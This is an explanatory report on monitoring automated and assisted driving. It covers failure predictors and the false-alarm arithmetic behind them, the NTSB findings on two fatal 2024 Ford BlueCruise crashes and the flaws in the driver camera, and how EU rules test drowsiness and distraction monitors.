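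Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are a newer candidate for driving software, and their confidence is no more reliable. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, two of them built for driving, on road scenes with added glare, fog, motion blur or lens blockage. On questions such as how many objects of a certain kind are in view, glare cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 42% to 30%. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew by about as much, from 50 to 63 percentage points, so its confidence apparently did not fall.

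Five models answered questions from French driving-theory tests about as accurately with degraded images as with clean ones. Even with clean images, their uncertainty scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, so the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The models were not tested on driving itself. They were also fairly small, at 10 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model might well do better.

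Calibrating an unreliable confidence score against known outcomes can make it usable. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with conformal prediction. The user chooses an acceptable rate of missed dangers, say 5%. The method then runs the monitor on examples with known outcomes and sets its threshold to keep missed dangers within that rate. When the monitor cannot confidently classify a planned path, it can return both "safe" and "unsafe".

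The guarantee holds only if new drives resemble the calibration examples, so it does not apply to a car's first dust storm. It also does not limit false alarms, because it caps only missed dangers, and a monitor that labelled every path unsafe would satisfy it.

### Training a second model on past failures

Engineers can also record when the driving system fails and train another model to recognise what those moments have in common, instead of looking for signs of uncertainty. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) divided about 150,000 short recordings from a car in Switzerland into three equal parts. They used one to train a driving network, another to train a predictor of that network's errors, and the last to test both. A network makes fewer errors on recordings it has trained on, so a predictor trained on those same recordings would underestimate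 how often the network fails.

Hecker and colleagues counted a failure if the network's steering or speed would differ from the human driver's by more than a set threshold at any point in the next 2 seconds. They then had the human drive during the riskiest 10% of the driving time. With thresholds of 10 degrees of steering wheel angle and 5 km/h, this scored 52.5% better on their safety measure than having the human drive for the same amount of time at regular intervals. With thresholds of 5 degrees and 2 km/h, it scored only 6.9% better.

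Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, treated the car as a black box and trained models to recognise the sensor data that came before disengagements on test drives. Either the car or the driver could trigger a disengagement. The test with BMW covered 14 hours on public roads and about 2,500 interventions, according to MfgRobots, a manufacturing site. The system predicted failures up to 7 seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 20%. Its main limitation is that it can only recognise situations of a kind it has seen before, as the researchers' university, TUM, acknowledged in *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*.

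Cheng and colleagues developed a newer monitor that reads the data passing between Apollo's modules, including the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. From the last ten frames of this data, it estimates whether the car will collide within 3 seconds. They tested it on 100 highway runs, 25 of which ended in a collision, and 177 intersection runs, 92 of which also did. They set the alarm threshold for two false-alarm rates.

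| Scenario | False-alarm setting | Dangerous moments caught | Alarms that were correct | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 47% | 20% | 2.3 seconds |
| Highway | 1% | 18% | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Intersection | 5% | 76% | 56% | 2.5 seconds |
| Intersection | 1% | 54% | 79% | 2.1 seconds |

The warning times are averages over the collisions that the monitor caught with at least three warnings in a row. The operator in Tempe took 3 seconds to resume control after an announced disengagement, so a 2-second warning is more useful to the car's brakes than to a driver. Cheng and colleagues took their 3-second horizon from research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

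The researchers also tried to correct the monitor's errors by using a search program to find simulated situations it judged wrongly, then retraining it on them. They tested the retrained monitor on the collisions that the original had missed. At the 1% setting, it caught 14% of the dangerous moments in those highway runs, up from 2%, and 12% in those at the intersection, up from 6%. Retraining helped, but the monitor still missed most of these moments.

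Xiong and colleagues trained a similar monitor for four end-to-end planners, using nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives by human drivers. The planners proposed a path for the next 3 seconds but never controlled the car. A plan counted as a failure if its path would have come within a metre of another road user's actual position, and 7% to 8% of plans did. The monitor uses the planner's internal data and the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.91 for all four planners, compared with 0.64 for Monte Carlo dropout on UniAD.

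That excellent score looks much less impressive in terms of alarms per minute of driving. Xiong and colleagues counted a run of consecutive alarms as one event and a run of consecutive failures as one episode. With a false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. They could not test a rate that drivers might tolerate, such as one false alarm an hour, because the test recordings lasted only 50 minutes.

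A monitor that relies on the planner's data also misses some of what the planner misses. Between 11% and 21% of the failures involved an object that the planner had not detected. For all four planners, a simpler version of the monitor that reads only the planner's internal data caught a smaller share of these failures than of the others.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means on the road

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough depends on how often the car really fails. Suppose a car exceeds its competence once in 100 hours, and its monitor checks for this every 10 seconds. The monitor makes 36,000 checks in that time, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 360 false alarms for each real failure, or one about every 17 minutes. Even if the monitor never misses a real failure, fewer than 3 alarms in 1,000 will be correct.

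In general, let *p* be the share of checks at which the car really is beyond its competence, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, *f* must be tiny too. In this example, the monitor needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.003% to raise only one false alarm per real event. If Kuhn and colleagues' 20% applied to every check, the monitor would raise 7,200 false alarms in 100 hours, or one every 50 seconds.

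The formula also explains much of the difference between Cheng and colleagues' two scenarios. At the 5% setting, 56% of the alarms at the intersection were correct, but only 20% of those on the highway were. The monitor caught more at the intersection, but danger was about three times as common there, at 8.7% of the test frames against 2.7%. Danger is far rarer on an ordinary commute than in either scenario, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower.

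The figure of 360 somewhat overstates how often the driver would be interrupted, because false alarms tend to come in clusters. If a stretch of odd light sets off ten in a row, the driver experiences one long alarm. Xiong and colleagues counted each cluster as one event, which lowers the count, but they still had a false alarm every two minutes at their strictest setting.

Designers can require more evidence before the car alerts the driver. In Cheng and colleagues' highway test at the 5% setting, requiring ten warnings in a row instead of one cut the share of collisions caught from 81% to 35%. Designers could also require two different monitors to agree. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in only 0.01% of checks, or 3.6 times per real event. But if each independently catches 80% of real events, both catch only 64% of them. Their false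 alarms are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the same patch of fog can set off both.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Engineers need examples of real failures to train a predictor or measure its error rates, but a good driving system produces few. A car that fails once in 100 hours has to drive 100,000 hours to produce 1,000 examples. Kuhn and colleagues had about 2,500 interventions. If they all came from the 14 hours of driving, the driver intervened every 20 seconds on average. Either the test car was far from ready for customers or many of the interventions were minor. A predictor trained on that car may not be much use on a better one, which fails in different places.

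The crash in Tempe left no doubt that the system had failed. When a driver takes over and no crash follows, it is much harder to tell whether the system was failing, because nobody can observe what the car would have done. It might have hit something, or it might have braked in time by itself. A predictor trained on such cases partly learns what makes drivers nervous. Engineers can also make the opposite error, labeling a near miss as successful driving because the driver didn't notice it.

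*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against using the disengagement rate as a safety indicator. It distinguishes disengagements the vehicle triggers after detecting a fault or dangerous situation from those the driver triggers. Written records often do not help identify the causes. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis that found disengagement reports from 2017 to 2021 repetitive and in many cases too sparse to reconstruct what had happened.

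Filtering out needless interventions is also risky. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software from recorded disengagements, searches the movements of nearby road users for a reason why the driver stepped in. If it finds none, it labels the disengagement "casual" and discards it. This is sensible when the driver took over out of boredom, but the search covers only road users that the car observed. If the driver braked for a pedestrian the sensors missed, the recording may not show the reason, and the filter would then discard one of the most valuable examples.

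Hecker and colleagues avoided the need for interventions by comparing the network with a human driver at every moment, but a difference from the human is not always an error. Their network failed most often at intersections, partly because it did not know the route. If the driver turned left and the network would have gone straight, that counted as a failure even if both choices were safe.

How failure is defined can make a predictor look much better or worse. Advani and colleagues trained a simple predictor that used only VAD's planned path, the car's own motion and the route instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92 when failure meant that the plan was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path. The AUROC fell to 0.70 when failure meant that the plan came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, which is closer to what matters for safety. The predictor also scored 0.92 at spotting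 plans that would point the car in the wrong direction, but mainly because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharp curves, it did little better than chance at telling good plans from bad ones.

Simulation solves part of the problem because researchers can let the crash happen. Cheng and colleagues know for certain which of their runs ended in a collision, but they cannot know whether real drivers, sensors and traffic would have behaved the same way.

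### When a false alarm costs little

The base-rate argument is strongest when every alarm interrupts the driver. A car can also respond by slowing down, which disrupts the trip much less when the alarm is false. Suppose each of the 360 false alarms in the earlier example makes the car drop from 100 to 90 km/h for 10 seconds. Each slowdown adds about a second of travel time, for a total of six minutes in 100 hours. Many drivers would hardly notice, whereas 360 needless takeover requests would probably lead them to switch the system off. So a monitor that is far too unreliable for requesting takeovers may still be good enough for slowing the car.

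Xiong and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in 1,000 simulated runs of staged dangerous encounters, with their monitor stopping UniAD's car whenever the estimated risk crossed a threshold. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. It fell from 36.6% to 0.6% with stationary obstacles and from 70.0% to 14.8% with vehicles approaching from the side. Braking helped less with oncoming vehicles, where the share fell from 85.2% to 55.6%. A rule that only checked whether the planned path overlapped the predicted paths of other road users reduced the overall share to 33.3%, which means that much of the benefit did not require a learned monitor.

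Every encounter in that test was dangerous, so it shows the benefit of braking but not the harm of braking unnecessarily. Once triggered, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there until the run ended. Stopping like that every two minutes on a motorway would be intolerable and would endanger the cars behind. The response therefore has to match the strength of the evidence. After a weak alarm, the car might only ease off the accelerator and leave a larger gap, keeping hard braking or a takeover request for a strong alarm.

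If the motorway is about to end or the fog is getting thicker, the car will still need a driver even if it slows down. It must therefore still estimate how long it can continue, which is the purpose of the fitness score in the MEDIATOR prototype. But slowing early can give the driver more time, as it did in the dust-cloud example.

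## Ford's driver camera in two fatal crashes

In early 2024, two Ford cars drove into stationary vehicles at highway speed while a camera in each car was rating the driver as attentive. Both were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise, a Level 2 mode, so the drivers still had to watch the road. On 24 February, one hit a stopped Honda at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March, the other hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down, and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. Neither Ford recorded any braking or evasive steering before impact, by the driver or by the car.

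The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), report HIR-26-02, examines both crashes. It concludes that the scenes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle, so avoiding a crash depended on the drivers. It also finds two flaws in the camera meant to keep them attentive. A very brief glance at the road reset the camera's timer, and the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

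### How the camera times its alerts

The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. The software uses the driver's eyes and head position to estimate where the driver is looking, and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the front windshield, the instrument cluster, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only looking through the front windshield counts as attention to the road.

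Ford defines distraction as looking away from the road for more than 5 continuous seconds. The first alert is a message in the instrument cluster and a chime. If the driver is already looking at the cluster, the chime comes 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

This works for a driver who looks down and keeps looking down. But the 5-second timer resets whenever the software detects a forward gaze, and a single observation of 0.2 seconds is enough. (After an alert for looking somewhere distant, such as the floor, the driver has to look at the road for longer. Ford told the NTSB that such cases are atypical.) A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without an alert, while watching the road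 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car covers about 540 feet during each look away.

Any timer has to reset at some point, because good drivers constantly glance away to check a mirror or their speed. The difficulty is deciding how long a driver must look at the road to reset it.

### San Antonio: glances too short to see the Honda

The Honda was visible from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had steered around the Honda about 5 to 15 seconds earlier.

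The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The camera system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The Honda came into view about 4 seconds before the second alert, when he was already looking away. After that alert, he still had ample time to stop or change lanes. The driver monitoring system saved a detailed record of the last 5 seconds before impact.

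| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road for 1 second in total. Each glance reset the timer, so the system gave no further alert and rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. When the first of these glances began, the Honda was about 390 feet away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the tyres allow needs roughly 350 feet to stop from that speed, so this was close to his last chance to stop in time. He could still have swerved later, or braked to reduce the impact.

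The camera also took a still picture 2 seconds before impact, in which his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. The gaze record shows him looking at the centre screen at that moment, and lowered eyelids are as consistent with glancing down at a screen as with falling asleep. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

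A driver could look at the road three times and still miss a stopped car. On an open highway at night, the main sign that a vehicle ahead is stationary is that its image grows quickly, and noticing that growth takes longer than noticing the vehicle. People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Traffic on Interstate 10 was sparse that night, so the driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

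None of his last three looks at the screen exceeded 2 seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance. The danger came from the pattern of looks rather than from any one of them. The NTSB adds the recorded looks together and concludes that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is a little too high, because most of the look that triggered the first alert came before those 30 seconds. Even so, he looked away for at least 10 seconds, the total at which a European test programme expects a warning, not counting any shorter glances between the two alerts.

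A better timer had a good chance of preventing this crash, but not the other one. If the system had added up the driver's looks away, or had required a longer look at the road before it reset, it would probably have kept alerting him as he approached the Honda. It's impossible to know whether he would have reacted in time, but he was sober and familiar with the car, and he had apparently looked up after both earlier alerts, since neither escalated.

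### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

The Philadelphia driver received one alert, 26 seconds before impact, and was looking at the road again within 3 seconds. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the system recorded her gaze as on the front windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence.

Investigators doubted this because of the camera's still picture from 2 seconds before impact. She is sitting upright with both eyes open, but her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel, is wrapped around a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone, with the thumb around it too. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but nobody was able to examine the phone, so she could have been using an app.

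On 21 November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the camera could miss this. At a Ford facility in Michigan, they sat a stand-in driver in a parked 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the seat, steering column and his posture until the camera's view matched the picture from the crash. He then looked at a series of markers, and at a phone held at the top of the wheel, while the investigators recorded which zone the software reported.

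| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield, left and right | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Switched between the two | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
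| The phone | Not tested | Windshield | Windshield |

The software was right about nearly everything except the phone. It counted looking at the phone, in either orientation, as looking at the road, because it estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but not how far away the driver is looking. From the driver's eyes, a phone on top of the wheel is in the same direction as the road. The camera image doesn't show the phone blocking the view either, because the camera faces the driver from below and the phone is mostly above the frame.

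A sufficiently precise camera could get around this by measuring how the driver's eyes turn slightly inward to look at something close. Software could also search the picture for a hand gripping a phone. The investigators noticed the object in a picture from the same camera, though only its lower edge was visible.

The test involved only one driver in one parked car, and he was 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash. The software made the same mistake with the phone in both positions, which is good evidence that the flaw exists. The test is weaker evidence about the crash, because it can't show that she was looking at the phone. She may have been looking past it at the road and failed to react for other reasons. The NTSB says only that the flaw "would have permitted" her to use a phone without an alert, and that phone use was likely.

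### Why the cars didn't brake

BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. By design, it does not slow down for stationary vehicles (those the sensors have never detected moving) when the car is traveling above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge support as a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that needless sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual gives general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention this limit.

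Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph only the driver and the automatic emergency braking could respond to a stopped vehicle. The emergency braking activates only when the combined radar and camera data indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

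The recording from Philadelphia shows that the system first detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving car 233 feet ahead and well to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system registered no vehicle ahead. The Elantra was 49 feet away when it was detected, and the detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. The forward camera never identified a threat, so the detection probably came from the radar alone. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and never requested braking.

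In San Antonio, the part of the car that should have saved this information recorded nothing about the crash. Other data show that emergency braking was switched on but the system did not request braking.

Carscoops' *US Escalates Ford BlueCruise Probe After Fatal Mach-E Crashes* mentions near misses in which drivers said that the cruise control failed to slow the car and the emergency system braked instead. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports a similar investigation of another company's driver assistance system, also over collisions with stopped vehicles.

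Ford's own engineers had set the 65 mph limit, so the company could have designed the car to alert the driver sooner, for example after 2 or 3 seconds, at speeds where the cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles. Instead, the car let drivers look away for 5 seconds at any speed before alerting them. In Philadelphia, the curve and the crest of the road limited the view of the Elantra to about 524 feet, which the Ford covered in 5 seconds at its speed. A driver who looked away just as the Elantra came into view would have hit it at about the moment of the first alert. At the speed limit of 45 mph, the same driver would have had nearly 3 seconds left to react and brake.

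Future cars should be better at braking for stopped vehicles. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. From 62 to about 90 mph, cars must still brake automatically, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB calculates that a car just able to stop from 62 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking from 74 mph at the same distance. According to a study it cites, that reduction in speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

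### Speed, alcohol and cannabis

The Philadelphia driver was drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol when she crashed was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A second blood sample contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. THC can stay in a frequent user's blood long after its effects have worn off, so the result doesn't show whether cannabis was impairing her.

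Ford built the camera to detect distraction, and it does not check for alcohol or tiredness. A separate Ford feature checks for tiredness in how the driver steers, so it works only while the driver is steering. In hands-free mode, neither system would detect a drunk or drowsy driver who kept facing forward with open eyes.

She was also driving 27 mph over the limit, in a work zone. Ford's cars have an optional setting that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without it. Drivers can have the setting allow up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have been 65 mph here, so the car's speed implies that the setting was off. At 45 mph, an attentive driver would have had almost 8 seconds to see the Elantra instead of 5. The NTSB also thinks the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the impact at that speed, because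 the model had done well in tests at around 45 mph.

These figures apply only if she had a clear view. The Genesis was ahead of her and could have hidden the Elantra for part of the time. The car saved only 2 seconds of data on the traffic ahead, too little to show when the Genesis changed lanes.

The camera was therefore a less important cause in Philadelphia than in San Antonio. If it had recognised the phone, an alert might have made the driver look at the road, as the earlier alert did, but she would still have been drunk and driving at 72 mph. Slowing the car to the speed limit would probably have helped more, because it didn't depend on her.

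Alcohol may have played a part in San Antonio too, but there it was the Honda's driver who probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3, nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped in the centre lane.

### Causes, recommendations and what has changed

The NTSB says the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and that overreliance on the automation led to the distraction. It lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. It attributes the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction, probably by a phone, and overreliance on BlueCruise. It lists her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

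The driver camera does not appear in either statement of probable cause. Its flaws are among the report's separate findings, and they lead to some of its main recommendations. The NTSB asks Ford to change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that it:

- warns about short looks away that add up over a longer period;
- distinguishes real looks at the road from looks at a phone or other object in the way;
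- times its alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with Level 2 automation. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is active, since drivers can currently turn it off, and to limit how far the system can exceed the speed limit. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle. The NTSB also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving when they do. NHTSA missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on such technology.

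The report also credits Ford with using a camera when some other carmakers relied on steering-wheel sensors alone, and with restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways. Despite its flaws, Ford's system was one of the better-rated ones.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The company's wireless data programmes did not report whether an airbag had deployed. Two of the recommendations to NHTSA would require Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and to record what the automation and the driver monitor were doing. Without such records, engineers can't find out how often a monitor rates a driver as attentive just before a crash.

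Ford responded that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the hearing. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the time that the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. The NTSB sent its recommendations on 14 April 2026 and asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot enforce the recommendations. Those addressed to Ford cover only new vehicles, not cars already on the road.

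On 25 April 2024, after the two crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in the 2021–2024 Mach-E. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025, focusing on how well the system detects stationary vehicles, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Ford’s BlueCruise System* (2025). NHTSA can force a recall, which Carscoops says could cover almost 130,000 cars. In March 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise and said it would review the recommendations.

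In December 2026, Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford had extended the system so that the 2027 F-150 pickup can drive hands-free while towing. The billion miles in the headline can't be used to calculate a crash rate because Ford has no reliable count of the crashes.

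## How driver monitors are tested for tiredness and distraction

Ford set its own limit on how long a driver could look away before the car gave an alert. The European Union sets such limits by law, and every new car there must be able to warn drowsy and distracted drivers. The drowsiness rule has covered new models since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. The distraction rule followed in July 2024 for new models and July 2026 for all new cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a distraction rule in March 2026 based on the European one, so other countries may follow. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a matching drowsiness rule from the same meeting.

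Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, tests driver monitors more strictly than the law requires. Driver monitoring is worth up to 25 points in its 2026 scheme, compared with 2 in the 2023 version.

Nobody knows how many crashes such warnings could prevent. The European Commission's drowsiness rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), lists fatigue as a factor in 10% to 25% of crashes in the EU. British police recorded it in only 3.3% of fatal collisions, according to Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. They think the police figure is almost certainly too low because it is hard to establish after a crash that someone was tired. Testers of driver monitors face a similar difficulty because they have to know how tired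 the driver really is.

### Signals from the eyes, head and steering

Most driver-facing cameras use infrared light, so they also work in the dark. To detect drowsiness, the software tracks the eyelids. One common measure is PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyes are mostly closed, usually measured over a minute or more. Another is the length of each blink, because a sleepy person's eyelids close and reopen more slowly. To detect distraction, the software estimates where the driver is looking. If the eyes are hidden, it may use the direction of the head instead.

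Head direction is a poor substitute for gaze when a driver moves only their eyes. Euro NCAP calls this a "lizard" movement, and uses "owl" for movements in which the head turns too. A driver reading a phone in their lap may barely move their head, so a system that can no longer track the eyes could easily miss the distraction.

Cameras can also have trouble with sunglasses, facial hair, some skin tones and unusual sitting positions. If a driver's eyes naturally open less wide, the software may mistake their normal expression for drowsiness.

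The older method monitors the driver through the car's movements. A drowsy driver makes fewer tiny steering corrections than an alert one and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in the lane varies more. Carmakers could measure steering cheaply because cars already had a steering-angle sensor for stability control. In 2007 Volvo introduced a system that tracked lane position with a forward-facing camera, and in 2009 Mercedes-Benz introduced one that combined steering movements with more than 70 other measurements, including crosswinds and road smoothness.

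Those extra measurements are needed because gusts of wind and bumpy roads can also make steering uneven. In towns, drivers steer and brake so often that the pattern is hard to find, so the drowsiness rule only requires a system to start working above 70 km/h.

### Why no yardstick measures sleepiness directly

The European drowsiness rule measures sleepiness by drivers' own ratings. About every five minutes, a test driver rates their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 (fully alert) to 9 (struggling hard not to fall asleep). Level 7 means sleepy but making no effort to stay awake, and level 8 means sleepy and making some effort.

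These ratings are cheap and easy to collect, but they depend on a tired person's judgment of their own tiredness. Two people in the same state may choose different numbers, and a single rating covers the previous five minutes, in which a driver could have nodded off and woken again. Asking for a rating may also rouse the driver slightly. The rule requires manufacturers to train participants in using the scale, which should reduce the differences between people but can't remove them.

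Manufacturers may use other measures if they show that these correspond to the Karolinska levels. One is an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It doesn't rely on the driver's opinion, but someone still has to decide which pattern counts as level 8, usually by comparing recordings with ratings or performance. Manufacturers may also have at least three sleep experts independently rate video of the driver.

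Makers may also check their systems against PERCLOS, a measure of eye closure, but this risks circularity. If a camera system detects drowsiness from eye closure, testing it against PERCLOS mainly shows that it measures eyelids correctly. A driver who is dangerously sleepy with open eyes would count as alert by both measures. Checking steering-based systems against lane-keeping errors has a similar problem, and wind, alcohol or phone use can also cause those errors.

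Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that testing against the Karolinska scale, a self-rating of sleepiness, measures the wrong thing. Optalert sells a rival drowsiness measure, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but self-ratings do have weaknesses.

### What a 40% pass mark lets through

A car must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and may do so at level 7. The manufacturer tests this itself with at least ten participants, either in a simulator or on the road with a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals. The system passes if its average sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes in which it gives a warning, is above 40%, or 35% for tests on open roads.

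The European Commission explains that the technology was relatively immature and it wanted a realistic target. That was reasonable in 2021, when many systems relied on steering alone. Industry experts interviewed by Deans and colleagues thought modern systems could meet a stricter standard.

An average can also hide large differences between people. A system that always detects drowsiness in five of ten participants and never in the other five has an average sensitivity of 50% and passes. The rule therefore lets manufacturers instead show statistically that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. The Commission prefers this second criterion, but manufacturers only have to meet one of the two.

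Ten participants are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose a system detects only a quarter of drowsy episodes on average, and each of ten participants has one episode on an open road. The system passes if it detects at least four of the ten, which will happen by chance about 22% of the time.

The method of counting makes passing easier still. A warning counts as a success if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. But a missing warning counts as a failure only if the driver reaches level 8 and, if testing continues, the next rating is also at least 8. In a hypothetical test, 20 drivers reach level 7 and go no further, and another 20 reach level 8 and stay there. The system warns 6 drivers in the first group and 5 in the second. It passes with 11 successes and 15 failures, a sensitivity of 42%, even though it warned only 5 of the 20 drivers it was required to warn.

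The rule requires the design to avoid or minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms. Its pass mark depends entirely on sensitivity, so a system that warned every driver every five minutes would score 100% on that measure.

The system may also take up to 5 minutes to start monitoring once the car exceeds 70 km/h, and the test can leave out results from a phase of up to 30 minutes in which the system learns how the driver normally steers. Someone driving home exhausted after a night shift could arrive before the system has to work.

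The approval authority's technical service, the laboratory that checks the car, reviews the manufacturer's results and runs at least one test of its own. But the manufacturer writes the procedure for that test. If no warning appears, the laboratory may repeat the test up to twice, and one warning is enough to pass. A pass shows that the system can produce a warning, but gives very little evidence of how often it will warn a real drowsy driver.

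### How long a driver may look away

The distraction rule is easier to test because a person can look down on request. It measures how long the driver looks into a zone that starts 30 degrees below eye level and includes the lap, the footwells and usually the lower part of the dashboard. The time limits come from the technical requirements in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023).

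| Speed | Time before a warning | Time if conditions hamper the system | Distance covered within the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 33 metres at 20 km/h, 83 metres just below 50 km/h |
| 50 km/h and above | 3.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 49 metres at 50 km/h, 126 metres at 130 km/h |

The limit covers only single long looks. A driver who looks at their lap for 3 seconds, glances up for 1 second and repeats this for an hour spends three quarters of the time looking down, yet the law doesn't require a warning. The software has to ignore very brief interruptions, such as a flick of the eyes, but the cutoff can be as low as 50 milliseconds, so Ford's practice of resetting the timer after a 0.2-second glance would comply.

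A review for the European Commission cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues with a threshold of more than 2 seconds of looking away in any 6-second period, whether in one look or several. The Ford driver in San Antonio looked away for 4 of his last 5 seconds, so a monitor using that threshold would have flagged him.

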